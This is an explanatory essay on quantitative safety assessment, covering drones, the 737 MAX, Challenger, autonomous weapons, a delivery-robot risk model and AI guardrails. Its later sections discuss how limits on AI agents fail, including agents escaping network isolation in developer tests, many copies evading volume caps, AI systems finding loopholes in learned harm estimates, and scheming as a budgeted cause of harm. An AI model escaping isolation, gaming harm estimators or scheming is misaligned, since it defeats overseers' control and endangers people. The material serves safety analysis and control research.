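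$$\text{allowed loss-of-control rate} = \frac{10^{-6}\ \text{deaths per hour}}{\text{people per km}^2 \times \text{crash area} \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{hit})}$$

Suppose every loss of control ends in a crash that kills everyone within an area of 10 square metres.

| People per km² | Expected deaths per crash | Allowed losses of control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 flight hours |
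| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

An operator who stays over farmland can meet the target with a drone that is 1,000 times less reliable than a city flight would require.

SORA does this with classes instead of exact figures. The operator finds a ground risk class from 1 to 10 using the drone's size, top speed and the population density under the flight. Measures that make a death less likely after a loss of control, such as softening the impact, can lower the class. If the class is still above 7, SORA does not cover the flight. The ground risk class and a similar class for air risk then determine an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level means a lower permitted rate of losing control and stricter requirements under 17 safety objectives, in areas such as design, maintenance and training.

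SORA assumes that an operator who meets the objectives at a given level will achieve the corresponding crash rate. EASA expects SORA's assumptions to be credible and conservative, but evidence of good training and maintenance does not measure the crash rate. Aviation regulators similarly accepted evidence of good development practice for airliner software.

SORA handles the possibility that a restriction fails better than most methods do. It sets separate containment requirements, which depend partly on how many people live next to the permitted area and whether a crowd gathers outdoors within a kilometre of it. Suppose the drone over farmland loses control once in 100 hours, the most the table allows, and the neighbouring town has 5,000 people per square kilometre. If one loss of control in 100 ends in the town, the town adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, five times the whole target. To keep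 the town's share to a tenth of the target, no more than one loss of control in 5,000 could end there.

A target per flight hour also does not limit the number of hours flown. Operators who together flew 10 million hours a year, each exactly meeting the target, would kill ten people a year. For displays with many drones in the air at once, EASA recommends separately examining failures that could affect them all.

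### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and the regulator both relied on pilots to keep a failure on the 737 MAX from doing harm. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, as measured by a single sensor. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

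Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, this rating assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, correct it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. They had a large effect on the required reliability, because the FAA allows a major condition to be 10,000 times more probable than a catastrophic one.

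Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and not the sensor fault that could cause it. A faulty sensor also makes the captain's control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, none of which the pilots faced in the simulator. Boeing therefore assessed how crews respond to a moving stabiliser alone, when it needed the probability that they respond correctly while also dealing with several misleading alarms, which make them less reliable.

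Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the aircraft entered service. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and called the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to react within four seconds. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told its customers or the FAA about the result. Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the crews who were supposed to act as its backup did not know it existed.

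On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault but switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and landed safely.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It described the symptoms and instructed crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The directive was the interim measure while Boeing redesigned the software, which the FAA expected to be ready by July 2019.

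In December the FAA estimated the risk with its standard method, which follows a chain of events from the fault to the unsafe outcome (National Academies, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*, 2022). The key assumption was that 99 crews in 100 would respond successfully within ten seconds (Polek, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). The FAA estimated about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

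Accounts differ on whether this estimate includes the effect of the directive to crews. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes in about 45 years if nobody made any improvements after Lion Air. The House Transportation Committee gives more than 15 crashes in 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, as the risk that remained with the directive in force. The committee had the FAA's analysis and a briefing on it, so its version is probably more accurate.

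Either way, the estimate for the MAX was far above the level at which the FAA must at least issue a directive. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives that level as 0.02 crashes over the life of a fleet, and the estimate was 770 times that.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly, and a short wait could have looked fairly safe. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is roughly one per 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet averaging 350 aircraft would fly about 230 aircraft-years in eight months, giving a 2.5% chance of a crash. But the crash rate is proportional to the share of crews who fail. If half of them failed instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 70%.

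On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing all 157 people on board. The flight data suggest that the crew did switch off the electric trim, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

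The NTSB describes three flights with the fault, two of which crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be about three in 10,000. Investigators look hardest at flights that crash, so two in three is surely too high a failure rate, but the record is very hard to reconcile with one in 100. The assumption also had little support. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer who had used the agency's method, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

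An instruction to crews reduces risk only by raising the probability that they prevent the harm, and that probability was the least certain number in the calculation. Grounding the aircraft would have reduced the number of demands to zero, whatever the crews could do. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two accidents, bringing the fleet to 387, so exposure grew by more than half while the interim instruction was in force.

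### Limits on autonomous weapons

Limits on place and time are central to the debate about autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person selecting each one. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a trained marine keeps it working better than a novice does. Military planners should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user.

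Wood applies this to missiles that home in on the strongest radio source. They behave predictably, but if a commander fires one where civilian transmitters are operating, it may hit one of those. In Wood's view the commander has then used a predictable weapon in the wrong place. The right limits on use can also make an imperfect weapon acceptable. Wood's example is an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench and operates only there and only for a short period. It may arguably need no direct human supervision, since artillery shells fired at the same trench involve no further judgement either.

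In the formula, the limit makes $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{inside})$ small even if the weapon is bad at telling soldiers from civilians, because no civilians are there. The limit does less to reduce the risk to soldiers who surrender, whom the laws of war also protect, because they may well be in the trench.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is more concerned with how much damage a weapon does before anyone can stop it. He calls this its damage potential, which depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long a person needs to notice the failure and intervene. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore argues that a military should add up the damage potential of every such weapon in operation. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific.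 Their computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line, because of a problem that testing had not revealed.

If an army sends out 200 weapons, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leaving its permitted area, an average of 0.2 weapons will leave per mission, whether or not the departures are independent. If they are independent, there is practically no chance that ten leave on the same mission. If a single software flaw causes all the departures, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 200 leave. So even if Wood's argument about one weapon in one trench is right, it isn't enough to decide whether an army should deploy hundreds.

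Scharre accepts that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings, which narrows the disagreement. How well a limit controls the risk depends on whether it can fail along with the weapon. A small supply of ammunition restricts the damage even if the software goes wrong, but a boundary enforced by the weapon's own navigation software may stop working in the same failure.

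### Limits on language models and agents

Operators can restrict language models in similar ways, particularly agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

| Limit | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: which programs the agent can use | Which kinds of mistake can do harm | A permitted tool can do more than the operator realised |
| Permissions: for example, reading files but not changing them | How bad a mistake is | Staff widen access for one task and never narrow it again |
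| Volume: a cap on messages or actions | The number of demands, and the damage done before anyone notices | Many copies of the agent each stay below the cap |
| Human approval of important actions | The share of mistakes that take effect | Reviewers approve without checking |
| Network isolation | Which outside systems a mistake can affect | The agent can reach systems that the operator thought were out of reach |

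Scharre's concept of damage potential applies directly to volume limits. If an agent wrongly edits 20 customer records a minute and staff take half an hour to notice, it damages 600 records. Requiring it to stop for review after 100 edits reduces this to 100. If 50 copies of the agent share the flaw and each has its own cap, they can still damage 5,000 records.

Scharre distinguishes systems that wait for a person's approval before they continue from systems that a person watches and can interrupt. Watching helps little if the system acts faster than the person can react. Approval gives more protection, but only if the person has enough information to make a real decision.

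The number of requests also affects how well approval works. Suppose one action in 1,000 that an agent proposes would do damage. A reviewer who sees 50 proposals a day and misses one harmful action in 20 lets one through about every 400 days. If the operator raises the volume to 1,000 a day and the hurried reviewer misses half, one gets through every two days. Harm rises 200-fold for a 20-fold increase in volume, so an analyst who kept using the old miss rate would underestimate the harm by a factor of ten.

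Disclosures in July 2026 showed that network isolation had failed in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the developers had assumed it would hold. Network isolation is the restriction for which an analyst is most tempted to set $P(\text{outside})$ to zero.

Even rare escapes can account for most of the estimated probability of harm. Suppose an agent has a one in a billion chance per task of harming an outsider while its isolation holds, and a one in 100 chance if it escapes. If it escapes in one task in 100,000, the probability of harm is about 10⁻⁷ per task, a hundred times the figure for perfect isolation. If a developer ran 100,000 test tasks without an escape, they could rule out escape rates above three in 100,000 with 95% confidence, but a rate at that limit would still give a probability of harm of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per task.

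## A complete calculation and its hidden assumptions

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives a small but complete calculation for a car whose only task is to brake for stationary objects.

### A published braking example

The car drives at a constant speed along a straight, one-lane road. Its perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object at regular intervals, and the car brakes as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the stopping distance, so the system makes several estimates between the point where the car should brake and the last point where it can still stop in time. The car hits the object only if every one of these estimates is above the threshold. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of objects multiplied by the probability of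 hitting any given object.

Whatever misleads the system in one sensor frame may well mislead it in the next. Suppose the car gets five frames in which to notice an object, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the probability of all five would be 10⁻¹⁵. Vaicenavicius and colleagues know little about the dependence, so they assume the worst case, in which the frames all fail together. The probability of a collision is then at most 10⁻³, the failure probability of the most reliable frame. To prove that a car is unsafe, they instead assume independence, because that assumption favours the car.

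In their example, road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 km, and tests show a miss probability below 0.001:

$$0.01 \text{ objects per km} \times 0.001 = 10^{-5} \text{ collisions per km}$$

The result is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km, which was the target. Both inputs are upper bounds, each with its own confidence level. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 5% plus 5%.

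Vaicenavicius and colleagues also calculate how much data this takes to show, with 90% confidence overall, that the car has at most one collision per million kilometres. If the rates of objects and misses are both half their limits, about 15,900 tests of the perception system and 26,500 km of observed road give an 80% chance of showing that each rate is within its limit. Testing the whole car directly would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision. The road data do not have to come from the car, and they remain valid when the manufacturer replaces the perception system.

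A needless stop does no harm in this example, but on a real road the car behind might hit the stopped car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (2025) treats unintended braking as the hazard and requires it to be no more common than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. A more sensitive detector may miss fewer objects but cause more needless braking, and the 2020 calculation would count only the reduction in missed objects.

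### A fleet of delivery robots

Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots on city pavements for a total of 600,000 hours a year. (All the figures for this fleet are invented.) About once every two hours of operation, somebody steps into a robot's path. The detector misses the person one time in 10,000. A separate backup sensor should then stop the robot, but it fails one time in 1,000. Because of a speed limit, only 10% of collisions injure anybody.

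| Step | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 600,000 hours × 0.5 | 300,000 |
| Detector misses | 300,000 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 |
| Collisions | 30 × 10⁻³ | 0.03 |
| Injuries | 0.03 × 0.1 | 0.003 |

The company should expect one injury in about 330 years. This result assumes that a detector miss does not make a backup failure more likely, that the robots never leave their limits, and that the analysis contains no serious mistake.

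Suppose instead that 5% of detector misses have a cause, such as slush on the front panel, that also disables the backup. As in the beta-factor model, the backup's failure probability after a miss now has two parts:

$$P(\text{backup fails} \mid \text{miss}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 = 0.05095$$

The 30 misses a year then lead to 30 × 0.05095 = 1.53 collisions, and a tenth of those cause injuries. That makes 0.15 injuries a year, 51 times the base case.

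Tests of the backup alone would again not reveal the shared cause. The company needs to know how often the backup fails after the detector misses something in real operation, and the whole fleet has only 30 such misses a year. By the rule of three, ruling out a backup failure rate above 5% takes about 60 misses with no backup failures, or two years of operation. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000, or 100 years. Engineers could create more misses by switching the detector off in a test yard, but the backup would have no slush on it, so those tests would also leave out the shared cause.

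Now return to the base case and suppose that the robots spend 1% of their hours outside their limits, perhaps in a crowd leaving a stadium and with the speed limit off. Demands rise to two an hour, the detector misses one person in 100, and half of the collisions cause injuries. The inside/outside formula needs a separate calculation for each part:

| Per year | Inside the limits | Outside the limits |
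|---|---|---|
| Hours | 594,000 | 6,000 |
| Demands | 297,000 | 12,000 |
| Detector misses | 29.7 | 120 |
| Collisions | 0.0297 | 0.12 |
| Injuries | 0.00297 | 0.06 |

The total is 0.063 injuries a year, 21 times the base case, and 95% of them happen in the 1% of hours spent outside the limits. An hour outside the limits is 2,000 times as dangerous as an hour inside because demands are four times as common, each demand is 100 times as likely to be missed, and each collision is five times as likely to cause an injury. If each robot spent no more than about an hour and a half a year outside its limits, those hours would add at most 0.003 injuries a year, the same number as in the base case.

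For the last change, return to the base case again and suppose that there is a 1% chance that the whole analysis is wrong, in which case the fleet injures 0.3 people a year:

$$0.99 \times 0.003 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.00597$$

This is about 0.006 injuries a year, or double the base case.

If the first two changes both apply, their effects multiply. With shared failures and 1% of hours outside the limits, the fleet injures about 3.2 people a year, roughly 1,070 times the original estimate.

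### Ranges instead of single values

The engineers are unlikely to know any of these inputs exactly. Suppose they are 90% sure that the demand rate and the injury share are each right to within a factor of two, the detector's miss rate to within a factor of three and the backup's failure rate to within a factor of five. Multiplying all the highest values gives 0.18 injuries a year, and multiplying all the lowest gives 0.00005. But all four inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the combined factor $f$ is

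$$\ln f = \sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 2.18$$

so $f$ is about 8.9, and the 90% range runs from 0.0003 to 0.027 injuries a year. The mean is 0.0072, well above the central value of 0.003, for the same reason that wider error bars raised the expected number of meltdowns in WASH-1400.

Both 0.063 and 0.15 lie outside this range, even though it seems wide. It covers errors in the four inputs but assumes that the formula is correct. To cover the hidden assumptions too, the engineers have to give each one a value and a range.

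| Change to the base case | Injuries a year | Range for the new input | Injuries a year over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of detector misses disable the backup | 0.15 | 0.1% to 10% | 0.006 to 0.30 |
| 1% of hours fall outside the limits | 0.063 | 0.1% to 5% | 0.009 to 0.30 |
| 1% chance that the analysis is wrong | 0.006 | 0.1% to 10% | 0.003 to 0.033 |

The company would therefore learn more from finding out how often its robots stray than from measuring the detector's miss rate more precisely.

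An analyst who wants an upper limit with a stated confidence can use the method from the braking example. If four bounds each have 95% confidence, their product is guaranteed only 80% confidence. To reach 95% overall, each bound needs 98.75% confidence, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.4. The detector must then pass 44,000 test encounters without a miss, instead of 30,000, to support the same bound. The product is a valid limit only if the backup's bound applies to its probability of failure after a detector miss.

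### The chance that the argument is flawed

The 1% chance of a wrong analysis has the smallest effect here, but it would have a far larger effect on a lower estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report on a catastrophic risk gives only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for a sound argument, the full probability is

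$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader's probability of catastrophe should be about 1,000 times the report's.

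The second term doesn't shrink when the calculated risk does. The table applies the robot fleet's figures (a 1% chance of a flaw and 0.3 injuries a year if there is one) to other calculated results.

| Calculated injuries a year | With the chance of a flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.033 | 1.1 |
| 0.003 | 0.0060 | 2 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0033 | 11 |
| 0.000003 | 0.0030 | 1,000 |

If the company fitted a backup 1,000 times as reliable, the calculated risk would fall by a factor of 1,000, but the overall estimate would only halve.

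Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flaws are common. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model suggests that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in about 88%. Many of these errors are harmless, so the figures don't directly give a value for $P(\text{not } A)$, but they make a value as low as one in a billion very hard to believe.

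An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using physics that did not yet include radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. To estimate the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct.

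One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York, put the probability that the collider would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had taken the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

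The claimed probability of disaster was even lower for the later Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument for safety had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the Earth given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantial argument for a figure that low.

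One objection is that a flaw in the calculation could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider analysis, for example, their new bound was 10⁻¹² a year, well below the old one. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero can barely fall but can rise a great deal. They are right about averages, because an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, which is negligible beside even a small chance that the true risk is one in 1,000.

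Critics also say that the argument would apply even to dropping a pencil, because nobody can rule out every way in which that might end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the reader's probability is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's.

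$P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ is harder to estimate because it must average over all possible flaws, from a misplaced decimal that barely matters to a missing hazard that matters enormously. For the robots, the company could check the figure of 0.3 a year against how often comparable machines have injured people. No comparable record exists for black holes that destroy the Earth. The argument is therefore more useful for showing that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a believable probability than for finding the right one.

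A second, independent argument can lower the chance that the conclusion rests on a mistake. The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that such holes would evaporate, the second was that any that did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires, and the third was that the survival of dense stars rules out the fast-growing kind. But arguments, like components, can fail together. If two safety teams work from the same hazard list, the second team's agreement is little evidence that the list is complete.

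### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought the loss of a shuttle was. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

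The estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much. The manufacturer's engineers put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The reliability of the solid-fuel boosters could be checked against the record of earlier rocket flights. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or 1 in 24. Feynman allowed for early design errors and for special care with parts, and concluded that a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. NASA officials replied that the record covered uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it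 ought to be.

The faulty part was a rubber seal in one of the boosters. Hot gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights, by as much as a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice what it predicted.

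Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000. A loss was therefore almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost two, or about one in every 68 flights.

Ord and colleagues' formula could have been useful before the accident. Suppose an official had been 99% sure that management was right and had given the engineers the other 1%. The official's probability of losing the shuttle on the next flight would have been

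$$0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

which is 11 times management's figure, and almost all of it comes from the view the official had nearly dismissed. Here, the engineers' estimate supplies the number that was missing in the black-hole case. It was not an exact number either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger case with warnings about AI, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to go on. Decision makers often have to work with imprecise and contested estimates from experts.

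### Failures that nobody listed

The robot calculation covers only accidents in which a robot fails to notice somebody and hits them. A robot might also catch fire, tip over on a slope, or block the pavement and force a wheelchair user into the road. Suppose one robot in 10,000 catches fire each year and one fire in five injures somebody. With 200 robots, that adds 0.004 injuries a year, more than the entire base case. A better detector would not reduce this figure, because the fire risk is added to the collision risk, not multiplied by it.

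The reviewers of WASH-1400 asked only that omitted accidents contribute little to the risk, but they had no way to measure that contribution. Feynman estimated the risk from undiscovered problems in the shuttle's engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Engineers had apparently fixed most of the causes. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, would bring at least one more surprise, a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. On his figures, undiscovered problems alone made the manufacturer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 unbelievable.

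Near misses allow a similar estimate. By a rule that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, the probability that the next event has a new cause is roughly the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If the robots record 200 near misses in a year and six have a cause that occurred only once, about 3% of future near misses will have causes that nobody has seen. This works only for events that the company records, and a robot that fails to detect a person may not log a near miss.

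Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour on real roads to come mainly from rare combinations of conditions. Engineers who understand how a system works may be able to predict some of these combinations from less extreme events. If nobody understands how the system works, the researchers think large-scale testing may be the only way to find the dangerous combinations.

### Systems that change after the assessment

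Software updates undermine a calculated estimate, just as they undermine a record of failure-free use. Feynman thought the shuttle's software checks were of the highest quality. Programmers tested every new line, then each section, then the whole program, and an independent team tried to make it fail. The final tests had found unexpected errors only about six times in all, and managers took this as a reason to cut the tests. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another, and recommended making fewer changes instead.

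Suppose the robot company updates its software every month, and each update has a 2% chance of making detector misses 100 times as common until the next one. The expected number of injuries becomes

$$0.003 \times (0.98 + 0.02 \times 100) \approx 0.009$$

a year, three times the base case, even though most years contain no bad update. A fault this large is easy to catch. Replaying 1,000 recorded encounters would produce about ten misses instead of the usual 0.1.

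A replay of the detector's encounters would not catch an update that makes the backup depend on the detector. If a programmer makes both sensors share a clock to save power, each may still pass its own tests while the fleet's risk moves from the base case towards 0.15 injuries a year. So after an update, the company has to check the assumptions behind the formula as well as the numbers in it.

### Bounding harm over all plausible hypotheses

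Ord and colleagues leave the chance and consequences of a wrong analysis to judgement. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating an upper bound on harm that allows for several competing explanations of the evidence. A guardrail would calculate this bound for each action an AI system proposes and block the action if the bound is too high.

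Bengio and colleagues compare the method to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could be dangerous, because the correct member may be in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safe, but it may come from a member with an absurd theory. They therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

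The method ranks the theories by posterior probability (the prior updated with the data) and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The kept theories form the set $I^\alpha$, and the bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

If α is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds for every action at every time with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The data need not be independent. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version that holds after enough observations, but it does not specify how many.

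The company can apply the same rule to the yearly risk of its robot fleet. Suppose it considers only two theories and assigns a probability of 95% to independent failures and 5% to shared ones. The chance of at least one injury in a year is 0.3% under the first theory and 14% under the second, so the weighted average is about 1%. The method discards the second theory when α is 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.3%, but keeps both when α is 0.03, which raises the bound to 14%.

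To be 95% sure of the bound even if the 5% theory is true, the company needs an α below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which means accepting the 14% bound at first. If the backup works after each of the next 90 detector misses, which takes about three years, the posterior probability of the shared-failure theory falls to around 0.05%. The method then discards that theory, and the bound drops to 0.3%.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. If the real danger is a battery fire and neither theory includes fires, the bound does not cover it. The company can add more theories, but each then gets a smaller share of the prior. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the guardrail would have to take account of some very far-fetched ones. The true theory's prior is also unknown, because nobody knows which theory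 is true.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. The player began with equal belief in each of 1,024 possible payout rules, one of which was always the true rule. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the player rarely died but earned little. With an α near 1, it blocked few actions and the player often died. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the possible rules. So even in a simulation that met the central assumption, the method showed no clear gain over averaging unless it was extremely cautious.

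A guardrail also has to learn about harm from records, which can be wrong. While the recording works, a theory about actual harm and one about *recorded* harm fit the data equally well. If the robots log an injury only when their bumper registers a hit, a theory that leaves out people who fall while avoiding a robot will fit the logs perfectly. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the set and treating interference with the records as a harm in itself.

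They also list other problems, including the cost of calculating the posteriors and the chance that an AI system finds loopholes in a learned estimate of harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic about the cost because he expects more computing power to bring the estimates closer to the true posteriors, so that safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. But more computing power would not make up for a missing theory or observation.

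Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later addressed part of this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They consider whether the predictor inside such a guardrail might be dangerous because it underestimates harm in a coordinated way. They bound the probability that training produces such a predictor by multiplying two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. The second is how many times larger training can make that share. To use invented figures, if the share is one in a billion and training makes it 1,000 times larger, the bound is one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, but they exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data are enough for the predictor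 to recognise the relevant hazards, which may be the most important question for unintended harm.

Other researchers let the system refuse to act or ask for help. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent hands control to a mentor when it needs to, but one of the guarantees still depends on the prior weight of the true environment. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) gives the agent no mentor but lets it do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. He proves that if every situation is far from anything the agent has seen, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial. Doing nothing must also be safe, which it isn't for a robot halfway across a road.

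## Use in release decisions and regulation for AI systems

Decisions about language models still rarely use numerical limits on harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed fictional example about RobotCorp, a company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

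The decision depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In its safety case, RobotCorp has to show that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million, counted over the working life of the robots built with the agent's help.

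### A risk budget

Barrett and colleagues divide this limit among three causes. One is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its operator does not share.

| Cause of harm | Limit over three months | Where the argument belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case on misuse |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Another separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | The RobotCorp safety case |
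| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

The limit for harm without human malice is therefore 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming. Barrett and colleagues did not write the separate case on mistakes, so nothing yet supports that half of the limit.

The limits can be added together only if every possible accident is assigned to exactly one cause. Barrett and colleagues assign an accident with several causes to the most important one, but they have not tested this rule on such accidents. For example, if a thief exploits a mistake in the agent's code, the people working on malice and the people working on mistakes may each leave the accident to the other group.

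This method divides the total risk that the company will accept into a share for each cause. The shares are requirements and don't measure how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes. Barrett and colleagues list as an open objection to their own case that the 1 in 10,000 figure isn't derived from anything. The equal split is also a starting assumption.

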